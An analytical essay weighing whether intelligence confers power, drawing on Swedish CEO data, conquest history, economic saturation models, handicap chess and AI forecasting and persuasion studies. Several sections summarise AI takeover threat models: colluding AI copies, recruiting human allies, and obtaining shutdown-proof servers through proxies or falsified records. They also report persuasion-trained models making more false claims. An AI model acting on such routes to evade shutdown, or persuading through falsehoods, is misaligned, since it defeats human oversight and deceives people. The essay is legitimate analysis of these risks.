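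For business, *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) used data on 1.3 million Swedish men, 26,000 of whom became chief executives. The data included each man's score on the reasoning test, his height, and a psychologist's rating of qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. The figures below, calculated from the paper's averages, are in standard deviations above the average Swedish man.

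| | Cognitive ability | Psychologist's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, large companies | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Chief executives, small companies | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Physicians | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Engineers | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Lawyers | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The people who run Sweden's largest companies are about as clever as its engineers and a little less clever than its doctors. They stand out much more on the psychologist's rating, though the two measures aren't fully independent, because the psychologists had seen the test results. Adams and colleagues estimated how much each trait mattered for becoming a chief executive, and gave the rating 58 per cent of the weight, cognitive ability 31 per cent and height 12 per cent. Patel's guess that height might track extreme power better than abstract intelligence does is wrong for this group, though running a company is very different from running a country.

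The three traits together leave most of the outcome unexplained. The median head of a large company earned more than 99.9 per cent of the population, but 5 per cent of the population had a better combination of traits. Among men with such combinations, more than a hundred times as many worked in lower management as ran large companies. Adams and colleagues suggest that connections, experience and luck made the difference.

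### Why a weak correlation can hide a real effect

*Intelligence and leadership*, a 2004 meta-analysis by Timothy Judge, Amy Colbert and Remus Ilies, pools 151 samples from 96 sources. The correlation between intelligence and leadership came out at 0.21, or 0.27 after a correction explained below. Squaring 0.27 gives about 7 per cent of the variation, which sounds like very little. (Leadership also went more closely with how intelligent people seemed to others than with their scores on written tests.)

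A correlation like that is easy to misread. Suppose 125 people are each scored from 1 to 5 on intelligence, drive and connections, with one person for every possible combination. A person's power is the sum of the three scores, so an extra point of intelligence always adds one point of power. Anyone with 13 points or more gets into the government.

| Intelligence score | People | In government | Chance of getting in |
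|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 6 | 24% |
| 4 | 25 | 3 | 12% |
| 3 | 25 | 1 | 4% |
| 1 or 2 | 50 | 0 | 0% |

Going from 3 to 5 in intelligence makes a person six times as likely to govern. But among the ten people in government, the correlation between intelligence and power is only 0.33, compared with 0.58 in the whole population. It is lower partly because the ten barely differ in intelligence, which statisticians call restricted range. The 0.27 from the meta-analysis includes a correction for this. It is also lower because people got into government with different combinations of traits. The one member with only a 3 for intelligence has a 5 for everything else, so within the government the less intelligent members tend to be better connected and more driven.

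Sweden's chief executives show the same narrowing. The spread of cognitive scores among the heads of large companies is less than two-thirds of the spread in the population. But men in the top 17 per cent for cognitive ability were more than twenty times as likely to get the job as men in the bottom 46 per cent. The first group supplied half of these chief executives, and the second only about 5 per cent. The ratio is rough, since there were only 148 such chief executives. It also isn't a pure effect of intelligence, because clever men tended to have higher ratings and more schooling too. Still, it's hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligence hardly matters.

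The same reasoning casts doubt on claims that leaders can be too clever. Fradera (2017), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes a study of 379 mid-level leaders, with an average IQ of 111, in which John Antonakis and colleagues found that very high intelligence could make leaders less effective. That may be true, but brilliant people who are still in middle management may be there because they lack something else, and that lack could explain why they are less effective. Among Swedish chief executives, pay kept rising with cognitive ability into the top 1 per cent of scores.

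The human data, then, support a moderate effect of intelligence on power. Intelligence greatly improves someone's chances of reaching a powerful position, but it explains much less about who has the most power among those who hold one.

### Trevithick and the hive mind

Patel explains the modest figures differently, arguing that intelligence mainly benefits groups. He takes this from Garett Jones, an economist at George Mason University and author of *Hive Mind* (2015). By Jones's figures, one extra IQ point is associated with roughly 1 per cent more pay within a country, while one extra point in a country's average IQ is associated with roughly 6 per cent more income per person.

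Part of the contrast arises because averaging over millions of people cancels out individual luck, which makes national figures correlate more tightly whatever the cause. But averaging out luck doesn't make the slope six times steeper, so either intelligence benefits people other than those who have it, or something else raises both test scores and incomes.

Jones argues for the first. He thinks that more intelligent groups save more, cooperate more and can run production processes in which one mistake ruins the product. In such processes, small differences in accuracy have large effects. If a product takes twenty steps, 36 per cent of the products work when workers get each step right 95 per cent of the time, and 82 per cent work when they get each step right 99 per cent of the time. To study cooperation, Jones compared experiments at American universities in which pairs of students repeatedly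 chose whether to cooperate or to exploit each other. He found more cooperation at universities with higher admission test scores, though other differences between the universities could explain this.

The national scores are a bigger problem. The best-known set comes from Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, who in 2002 had test data for 81 countries and estimated scores for another 104 from nearby countries. Some of their samples were tiny or unrepresentative. They put the average for sub-Saharan Africa below 70. When Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the literature in 2010 with explicit rules about which studies to include, they got about 82, and doubted whether Western tests measure the same thing there as in the West. International school tests in maths and science are much better data, and they also correlate with economic growth, so the pattern doesn't depend entirely on Lynn and Vanhanen.

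Better data don't settle the direction of cause, however. In Terviö's Finnish records, the average score on the army's nine-point scale rose from 5.05 for conscripts born in 1962 to 5.87 for those born around 1975. The rise was worth about six IQ points, and the army had to rescale the test. Finland was also getting richer and expanding its schools in those years. If prosperity raises test scores, some of Jones's steep slope reflects the effect of income on intelligence.

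Patel uses Trevithick, who died poor despite his steam engine, to show how a group can gain from intelligence that does little for the person who has it. The engine helped to make railways possible, and Patel thinks that having many people like Trevithick helped Britain to build a global empire. There's decent evidence for the general pattern. Terviö cites a Finnish study in which about 7 per cent of men with the top score in visual reasoning became inventors, compared with less than 1 per cent of those below the median. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators in the second half of the twentieth century captured only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations.

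James Watt, the other famous steam engineer, died rich. He had a wealthy partner, Matthew Boulton, and an act of Parliament that extended his patent to 1800. It is hard to argue that he was much cleverer than Trevithick, and there is no sign that the British as a whole were cleverer than the French or the Dutch. Britain had coal, a navy, deep capital markets and many skilled mechanics, which helped make Trevithick's talent useful to it. The example supports Patel's point that the gains from intelligence go elsewhere, but it doesn't show that national intelligence made the empire.

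### Cortés and Pizarro

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, argued in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) that small groups with better tools and plans have overpowered whole societies several times. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men. Kokotajlo stresses that the invaders' technology was better but not overwhelmingly so, that they knew little about the places they invaded, and that they fought among themselves. He reasons that an AI system might not need an enormous lead to take over either.

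Nobody has reason to think that Cortés was more intelligent than Moctezuma, the Aztec emperor. The Spaniards' advantages were steel, horses, guns, ships and information. Pizarro knew how Cortés had seized Moctezuma, while the Inca emperor Atahualpa had never heard of Mexico. The conquests are therefore evidence about what a group with better equipment and knowledge can do. They are relevant to the intelligence account only if a very intelligent system would first acquire similar advantages.

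Even then, the Spaniards had help from local peoples. At the final siege of Tenochtitlan, Cortés had fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of allies. The most important allies were the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs. They had taken Cortés in after the Aztecs drove him out of the city in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men, and they saw the Spaniards as useful auxiliaries in their own war. In Peru, the Cañari and other peoples whom the Incas had conquered joined Pizarro.

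Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed a large part of the capital's population, including Moctezuma's successor. Before the epidemic, Cortés had used bluff and nerve to enter the city and take Moctezuma hostage, but he couldn't hold it, and he took it for good only after the disease had struck. In Peru an epidemic, probably smallpox, seems to have arrived before Pizarro did. It killed the emperor and his heir and set off a civil war, which Atahualpa had only just won when Pizarro arrived.

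Kokotajlo's third case, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, helps separate these causes. Albuquerque captured Goa, Malacca and Hormuz between 1510 and 1515 with small forces, and the people there were not especially vulnerable to European diseases. However, he captured ports rather than whole empires. After readers pressed the point about disease, Kokotajlo added the caveat that such conquests may need a time of chaos and disruption.

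The Spaniards also relied heavily on existing hierarchies. Atahualpa went on giving orders from captivity, and his subjects obeyed by filling a room with gold for his ransom. The Spaniards could take over a system of tribute and command that already reached millions of people. They did far worse where no such system existed. The Mapuche of southern Chile, who had no emperor to capture, faced the same steel and diseases, but they killed the Spanish governor in 1553 and kept much of their land out of Spanish hands for the rest of the colonial period. That comparison favours the power account, since similar invaders got very different results depending on the institutions they found.

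### From people to machines

Every conscript in the Nordic studies, whatever his score, could open a bank account, sign a contract, own shares and stand for election. Because they all had this legal standing, the data can't show how much intelligence achieves without it, and AI systems start without it.

In the imaginary government above, the scores are added, so an AI system with the minimum of 1 for drive and 1 for connections could still get in with an intelligence score of 11. If the scores were multiplied instead, and a system with no legal standing scored zero for connections, no amount of intelligence would help. Within the human range the two rules can give similar results, because hardly anyone scores zero. The results differ sharply for a mind that is far outside that range in one respect and scores zero in another. A defender of the intelligence account would say that a clever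 enough system can acquire connections, as Cortés did. He had no authority in Mexico, and under Spanish law he was defying the governor who had sent him.

Trevithick's ideas enriched strangers because other people built on them. But a company that runs a hundred thousand copies of one model has a group's worth of intelligence under a single owner, so gains that once spread across a country could go to that company. For the copies to keep the gains themselves, they would have to work together against the owner, and we can't infer from Jones's findings about cooperation among people whether they would. If they did, and they thought many times faster than people, anyone trying to respond would have less time. Cortés needed two years to defeat the Aztecs, who used some of that time to drive him out.

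The conquests suggest that an AI system without an army would look for people who had an army, money or political office and expected to gain by helping. Such people are easy to imagine. But the Aztecs and Incas had no warning, whereas potential allies of an AI system can read about the Tlaxcalans, who kept some privileges for helping Spain but lost their independence.

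## What intelligence needs besides itself to have effects

Besides allies and legal standing, a clever system could lack the patients needed for drug research, the measurements needed for physics, or the time needed for nearly everything. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, tried to list what limits intelligence in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay about what AI could achieve if things go well.

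He borrows his method from economics. An air force needs planes as well as pilots, and once every plane has a pilot, hiring more pilots achieves little. Amodei asks the same about intelligence: how much does being smarter help with a particular task, and how soon? The system he has in mind is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. Each copy works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and can do anything a person could do from a computer. Amodei doubts that even this country would transform the world in days, and he finds it just as implausible that it would add very little. He expects five things to limit it:

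- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones
- missing data, as in particle physics, where researchers have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them
- intrinsic complexity, which makes some systems nearly impossible to predict far ahead
- constraints from humans, such as laws, habits and fears, which have held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators
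- physical law, which forbids travel faster than light and sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information

The complexity limit can be severe. If the errors in a weather forecast doubled every day, measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely would extend the useful forecast by only ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. A further thousandfold improvement would add another ten days.

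Constraints from humans differ from the others because they depend partly on whether the system accepts them. Amodei assumes an aligned AI, which would not want to break laws or hurt people to get a result, and leaves unaligned AI to discussions of risk. A system trying to take over a country would not wait for legal approval, as a company with a new drug does. But people could still refuse to help it, call the police or cut its power, and they would be more likely to do so once they saw it breaking rules.

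### Finding a way round

Amodei expects these factors to limit intelligence heavily at first. He thinks it will get around most of them over time, but never physical law. Researchers might learn from cell cultures what they now learn from live animals, or build instruments to collect the missing data. They might also help set up jurisdictions where clinical trials involve less bureaucracy.

Dario Amodei thinks that about one major discovery a year, usually a new technique for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He believes that more and better researchers could make such discoveries ten times as fast. One of his examples is the gene-editing technique CRISPR, which comes from a bacterial immune system. Biologists had known about that system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. This is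 good evidence that insight is sometimes what is missing. It is weaker evidence of how often that happens, because people remember CRISPR precisely as a case where a clever idea was enough.

Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), expects slower progress than Amodei does because he thinks human imperfections and existing laws and institutions are more binding. Other readers objected that Amodei underrates how fast a system could get around the obstacles. They asked why AI should stay only somewhat smarter than the best humans for five or ten years, and how anyone could be confident that an AI would find no shortcut after giving a problem far more thought than humanity ever has. Capable robots, for example, might run experiments ten times as fast as people. Amodei expects AI to help build better AI, but he thinks this will matter less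 than people imagine because the other limits will still apply.

Whether a very intelligent system can get around a bottleneck depends largely on whether the workaround needs the same scarce resource as the original route. A bigger particle accelerator would supply data, but building it takes money, construction work and time. Looser rules for clinical trials need a government willing to pass them. A better method for analysing old results needs neither new facilities nor new rules, and a very intelligent system could presumably find many such methods.

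### A ceiling or none

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) uses a standard economic approach to inputs that need each other. It divides the economy into a physical sector, which acts on the world as an arm or an excavator's shovel does, and an intelligence sector, which makes that action less wasteful. A perfect controller could run a car factory at its mechanical limits but not beyond them. The paper also counts work as physical if someone has to do it in person, such as surgery, classroom teaching or arguing a case in court.

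In a simplified version of their model, with equal weight on the two sectors, total output is

$$Y = \left(0.5\,P^{r} + 0.5\,I^{r}\right)^{1/r}$$

where *P* is physical input, *I* is intelligence input, and *r* sets how easily one can replace the other. Economists usually convert *r* into an elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − *r*), which is higher when replacement is easier. The model's name, "constant elasticity of substitution", means that this number stays the same however much of each input there is.

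If *P* stays at 1 and *r* is −1, the formula becomes 2/(1 + 1/*I*), so raising *I* from 1 to 10 raises output from 1 to 2/1.1, or about 1.82. If *r* is 0.5 instead, the same increase in *I* raises output from 1 to the square of the average of 1 and √10, or about 4.33.

| *r* | Elasticity | *Y* at *I* = 1 | *Y* at *I* = 10 | *Y* at *I* = 1000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2 |
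| −2/3 | 0.6 | 1 | 2.11 | 2.79 | 2.83 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 4.33 | 266 | none |

When *r* is below zero, there is a limit to what even infinite intelligence can achieve, which Kording and Marinescu call intelligence saturation; there is no such limit when *r* is above zero. Two people who agree about how fast AI will improve could therefore disagree by a factor of more than a hundred about what it will achieve, because they assume different values of *r*. Kording and Marinescu think this explains much of the disagreement between economists, who tend to expect modest effects, and AI experts who expect explosive growth.

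Nobody has directly measured *r* for intelligence and physical work. In their main case, the middle row of the table, Kording and Marinescu use an elasticity of 0.6, taken from studies of capital and labour in American manufacturing. They reason that capital resembles the physical input and labour resembles the intelligence input. This estimate is a reasonable placeholder, but how easily factory workers and machines substitute for each other may be a poor guide to how far a superhuman engineer could make up for a shortage of machines.

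The ceiling also depends on the weights. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.6, output can never reach three times its starting level. In their simulations, Kording and Marinescu give the physical sector a weight of only 0.2, mainly for illustration, which raises the ceiling to about eleven times the starting level. Output saturates in both cases, but people living through an elevenfold increase in what an economy or an army can do would hardly experience it as a limit.

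The physical input, *P*, can grow too, and doubling it doubles the ceiling. A system that designs better robots or persuades investors to build factories therefore raises its own ceiling. Technology can also turn physical tasks into virtual ones, which raises *r*. The ways around the obstacles that Amodei hopes for would raise either *P* or *r*. Kording and Marinescu answer that physical things improve slowly. By their figures, the average price of an industrial robot fell by about four-fifths between 1995 and 2025, while the price of getting AI to do a given task halves roughly every six months.

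Their historical evidence for saturation is suggestive at best. They cite a plateau in Swedish earnings, which does not appear in the Finnish data. They also cite findings that research productivity falls by 8 to 10 per cent a year, even as the number of researchers rises. But researchers may have already found the easy ideas. That would also limit what intelligence can do, but for a different reason, and buying more laboratory equipment wouldn't solve it.

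Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University (not the Jones who wrote *Hive Mind*), applies a similar model to research in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He treats a project as a long list of tasks, some done by people and some by machines, with a bottleneck parameter that plays the role of *r*. He and Mohammad Ahmadpoor had earlier estimated this parameter for hundreds of fields from how results vary with the people on a team, and the typical value was about −1. Equipment and other non-labour costs make up about a third of research spending. On those figures, if machines became infinitely good at everything they already do in research, progress would speed up by a factor of only 2.25. If AI could improve only half of those tasks, because the rest depend on physical equipment such as telescopes and centrifuges, the factor would be 1.44.

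Automating more of the tasks people now do makes a much bigger difference. Infinitely capable AI that took over a quarter of them would quadruple the rate of progress, and taking over 90 per cent would make progress up to 225 times as fast. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. Defenders of the intelligence account can partly welcome this, since they define intelligence as doing well across many situations. But they can't assume that intelligence is enough for tasks that need hands, a licence or somebody's consent.

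### When there is an opponent

Neither model includes a rival. Someone trying to cure a disease cares about how much gets done, but someone fighting for control of a country only has to do better than the other side.

Suppose two rivals have the same physical resources, *P* = 1, and *r* is −1. One has *I* = 10 and the other *I* = 1000, so their outputs are 1.82 and 2.00. A hundred times the intelligence produces only 10 per cent more output. How much that helps in a contest depends on how reliably the stronger side wins. Suppose the odds of winning equal the ratio of the two outputs raised to a power *m*, where a higher *m* means the stronger side wins more reliably. With *m* = 1, each rival's chance of winning is proportional to its output, and the more intelligent one wins 52 per cent of the time. With *m* = 20, it wins 87 per cent of the time, even though its output is still only 10 per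 cent higher.

Resources can also decide which rival wins. If the more intelligent rival has only a tenth of the physical resources, its output drops to 0.20, and more intelligence will not raise it. That rival would win the lottery about one time in ten and hardly ever win the other contest.

Chess players have a formula for how far a relative advantage goes. In the Elo rating system, a player whose rating is *D* points above the opponent's has an expected score of

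$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

with a win counting as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal players expect 0.5 each. A lead of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. Only the gap matters, so if both players improve by 400 points, nothing changes.

### Chess without a queen

Handicap chess, in which the stronger player starts with pieces missing, shows how much skill it takes to make up for lost resources. Enthusiasts have built versions of the engine Leela Chess Zero for this kind of play. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports a match with prize money, in which the humans had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. Playing without one of its rooks, the engine won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against players with an average rating of 2166. Its score of 0.71 corresponds to a lead of about 155 Elo points, so it performed like a human rated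 2321.

Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs these bots, estimates that at this pace the engine would be evenly matched with a human rated about 2400 if it gives up a rook, and with one rated about 2600, a strong grandmaster, if it gives up a knight. He values a rook at about four pawns and a knight at about three, so in this range, giving up one more pawn's worth of material lowers the engine's playing strength by about 200 rating points.

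Kaufman values a queen at about eight pawns. In March 2026 he offered $300 to the first strong player to win a series of blitz games in which the engine started without its queen and the human without a knight. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games, with three minutes per player plus a second a move. Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, finally won by 20 to 14. Nobody else scored even. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Hikaru Nakamura, another top blitz player, lost blitz matches to the engine by 14 to 2 when it gave up a knight and by 9.5 to 4.5 when it gave up a rook. Nakamura drew a match at queen odds, played at an even faster pace.

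Time matters as much as material. Without a rook, the engine performs at about 2900 in blitz against top grandmasters, but it performed at only 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. The extra time to think was worth nearly 600 points to the humans, about three times the difference between the engine playing without a rook and without a knight. Even then, they had to play almost perfectly to win. Every win against the engine at rook odds in Jerusalem took an accuracy of at least 97 per cent by the usual computer measure.

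Raw chess strength doesn't explain these results. In the experiment described in *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, an ordinary engine without its queen could not reliably beat an amateur. A commenter suggested that this was because ordinary engines choose moves as if the opponent will reply perfectly. Playing without a queen is then hopeless, so the engine passes up most of its chances to attack. The handicap versions are designed for an opponent who is good but makes mistakes, and they steer towards positions where people tend to go wrong. A system at a disadvantage may therefore gain more from understanding its opponents than from calculating further ahead.

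Even a perfect player, however, can't checkmate with only a king. The chess results support the idea that intelligence can make up for a large shortage of resources, but they don't show that it can make up for having none.

### How far the analogy goes

Chess has fixed rules and involves little luck. Both players see the whole board and take turns, and the weaker one can't get help or switch the opponent off. Narayanan and Kapoor think that games give people misleading intuitions for reasons like these. They argue that in many real-world tasks, part of the error comes from chance, which no amount of skill can remove. Games also allow endless practice in which mistakes do no harm. The program AlphaZero learned chess within hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades, because mistakes on a real road can kill people. Kaufman's bots had played over a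 million games by December 2025, but a system trying to seize power couldn't practise against governments on that scale.

Luck reduces the advantage that skill gives. If a coin toss decided half of all games and skill decided the rest, a player with a 400-point Elo lead would have an expected score of 0.70 instead of 0.91, which is what a lead of about 150 points normally gives. But luck tends to even out over many rounds. Someone with a 70 per cent chance of winning each round will win a best-of-21 match about 97 per cent of the time. Chance therefore protects the weaker side much better when the stronger side gets only one attempt and suffers badly if it fails, as coup plotters usually do, than when the stronger side can learn from a loss and try again.

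Outside chess, the rules are not fixed, which could favour either side. A clever player can acquire new pieces, bribe the referee or start a different game, but opponents can also change the rules, form an alliance or build AI systems of their own.

### Numbers and speed

Amodei is optimistic about production, but he also worries about rivalry. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he returns to the country of geniuses and asks how a national security adviser should react if 50 million of them appeared, thinking ten times as fast as we do. He thinks that if they chose to, they would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world". They would have no bodies, but he points out that they could take control of existing robots, and that people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met.

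His geniuses are brilliant, numerous and fast. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had argued earlier that AI systems wouldn't need to be brilliant to defeat humanity. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, he supposes that AI systems no more capable than humans are working together to overthrow humanity. He sets aside their reasons and asks only whether they could succeed.

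Karnofsky's argument depends on training a model taking far more computing power than running it. He used estimates from a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra and assumed that the first human-level system would arrive around 2036. He calculated that its makers could use the computers that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a thousand times Google's workforce, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one. The starting number is uncertain, since Amodei's similar calculation gives only "millions" of copies, but even a few million skilled workers with a common purpose would be a formidable organisation.

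This argument partly supports the power account if we count the copies a system starts with as resources. Karnofsky's systems are dangerous because somebody has supplied a huge amount of hardware, and whoever owns the hardware can turn it off. He expects the systems to get round this by finding computers that are safe from shutdown. They might offer people money or valuable inventions to rent servers and property in their own names, or give a company false records so that it believes its machines are doing ordinary work. He admits this is speculative. Each extra human ally might also reveal the scheme, though people already rent servers to strangers without asking many questions.

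Speed could also make up for a lack of brilliance. The chess results suggest that an opponent who thinks much faster would, in effect, force people to play blitz. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most tasks don't require rapid calculation or reactions, and that for those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools and stay in control of the overall system. Amodei's first limit also applies, because thinking a hundred times faster doesn't make concrete set or a parliament vote any sooner. Speed should help most in contests that take place almost entirely inside computers, such as breaking into a network before its defenders can repair it.

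Karnofsky also considers the objection that many companies and governments will have AI, so no single system could overpower the rest. He answers that if AI systems cooperate with one another and share goals that differ from ours, the outcome depends on the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans. This answer relies on the cooperation he assumed at the start. If the systems guarding banks, power stations and armies keep working for the people who run them, the attacking AIs lose much of their advantage in numbers and speed, because the defenders also have millions of fast copies.

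## Whether AI capability has turned into influence so far

In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions that we can now check against AI systems' own record outside examinations and games. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple software to help them. They predicted the same about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. A system that had to gain power through people would need both skills, and Bostrom's list of superpowers includes similar ones.

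Their reason is what they call *irreducible error*, the part that comes from chance. Suppose a candidate really has a 70 per cent chance of winning. A common penalty for forecasts, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. If *p* is the true chance and *f* the forecast, the average penalty is

$$p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

If an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70 per cent has an average penalty of 0.21, and one who says 60 per cent has a penalty of 0.22. Even a perfect forecaster would beat the weaker one by only 0.01, because the rest of the penalty is due to chance. Narayanan and Kapoor think trained people are already close to this kind of limit in both forecasting and persuasion. They admit that people have minor weaknesses, such as poor calibration when forecasting and limited patience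 when persuading, and that it isn't clear how much the predictions should allow for these.

### Forecasting

Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, runs a seasonal contest, the Metaculus Cup, open to both people and AI systems. In summer 2025 the best AI system, from the British start-up Mantic, came eighth. According to NDTV's *AI Beats Humans In Predicting Future At International Competition* (2025), contestants forecast 60 events, and Mantic's system scored just over 80 per cent of the top human forecasters' average.

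A year later, a bot was leading the contest. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places on 20 August. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. AI systems held the top two places when the contest ended in September. No AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

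With so many entrants, luck helps decide who comes first. Metaculus also runs a more careful comparison, FutureEval, in which a team of ten professional forecasters competes with a team of the ten best bots. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions on subjects ranging from elections to Tesla deliveries. Metaculus also gave 99 of the questions to the professionals and hid their answers from the bots. It picked the bot team using only the other questions, so a bot couldn't get onto the team through lucky guesses on the 99. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

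The bot team's average score against the professionals is below. Zero would be a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The scores are based on the logarithm of the probability that each team gave to what happened. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the true outcome about 82 per cent as much probability as the professionals did, and a score of −0.26 means 99.7 per cent. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, calls the summer gap far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually. A larger team of all 274 bots did worse, scoring −12.08.

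A second benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues identified by their unusually good forecasting records. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) explains the scale. A forecaster who was always certain and always right would score 100, and one who called everything 50-50 would score 50. Superforecasters score 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. Language models with no special tuning score just over 61. Even the top score is far from perfect foresight, since a forecaster could reach it by giving a 68.9 per cent chance to everything that then happened and 31.1 per cent to everything that didn't.

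The tie between AI systems and superforecasters is less certain than the precise scores make it look, because ForecastBench last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to adjust for differences between their questions and the ones AI systems answer now. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* acknowledges that this adjustment gets less reliable with time, and describes the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

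In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects to the questions themselves. One asked whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which is of little use to a foreign ministry. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems may be copying prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices work as probabilities. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked all 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August. None of them, including the superforecasters, had demonstrably beaten the market price they were shown. This weakens the case that AI systems have independent judgement. It also supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because we would expect neither people nor machines to beat market prices if most of the remaining error were chance.

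Taken literally, their prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans still holds, since a tie isn't outperformance. But the bots went from a clear defeat to a near-tie in about a year, and we'd see a tie at this point whether their progress was about to stop or to continue past the human level. Irreducible error implies that scores should now level off near those of the best people. The change between spring and summer 2026 was too small to show whether that is happening.

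One hint that forecasters have not reached the limit is that the top ones, human and AI, have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year (Alexander 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*). In summer 2026 they saw only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI solved one. Mistakes that keep going in the same direction can't all be chance. AI may be an unusual subject, though, and some experts don't think the forecasts were bad.

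To steer events, a superhuman forecaster would need to know what would happen if it took one action rather than another. Tests about a year ago found that AI systems were significantly worse at such conditional questions than at ordinary ones, and the experts Alexander spoke to still rank them below top superforecasters. Somebody would also have to act on the forecasts, and Alexander notes that it is hard to persuade politicians to take forecasts seriously.

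Betting can turn forecasting skill into money, because a market pays whoever is right. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Alexander believes him, though founders whose systems lost everything have less reason to talk about it. If the story is true, the AI's forecasting skill quickly made a lot of money, which went to the person who owned the account.

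### Persuasion

Most persuasion experiments measure what people say they believe, but Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about what people do at their own expense. They criticise an evaluation of language models in which participants in some tests only reported whether they believed a claim after talking to the AI. Other tests measured whether participants would give up something small, such as a £20 bonus, to charity, but people often give to charity anyway. Neither kind of test shows much about whether an AI system could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

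There is strong evidence that AI can change people's opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments in which 76,977 people in Britain discussed political issues with language models (*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, *Science*, 2025). They tested 19 models on 707 issues and measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. The most persuasive combination of methods moved people by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points if they had started out opposed. Between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later, which is durable for a single conversation.

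Hackenburg and colleagues also found that training a model specifically to persuade raised its persuasive effect by up to 51 per cent, and better instructions raised it by up to 27 per cent. Size mattered less, with ten times as much computing power in training adding only about 1.6 points. The persuasive versions worked mainly by making more factual claims, and more of those claims were false. A developer's decision to train a model for persuasion therefore had more effect than making the model bigger, which fits the power account's emphasis on whoever controls the system. Defenders of the intelligence account can reply that size is a crude measure of intelligence and that no model in the study was far beyond human ability.

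People are harder to persuade when they already have firm views. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had Americans talk to chatbots before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved Trump supporters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and a chatbot arguing for Trump moved Harris supporters about 1.5 points towards him. These points measure how far people moved on the scale, not the percentage who changed their vote.

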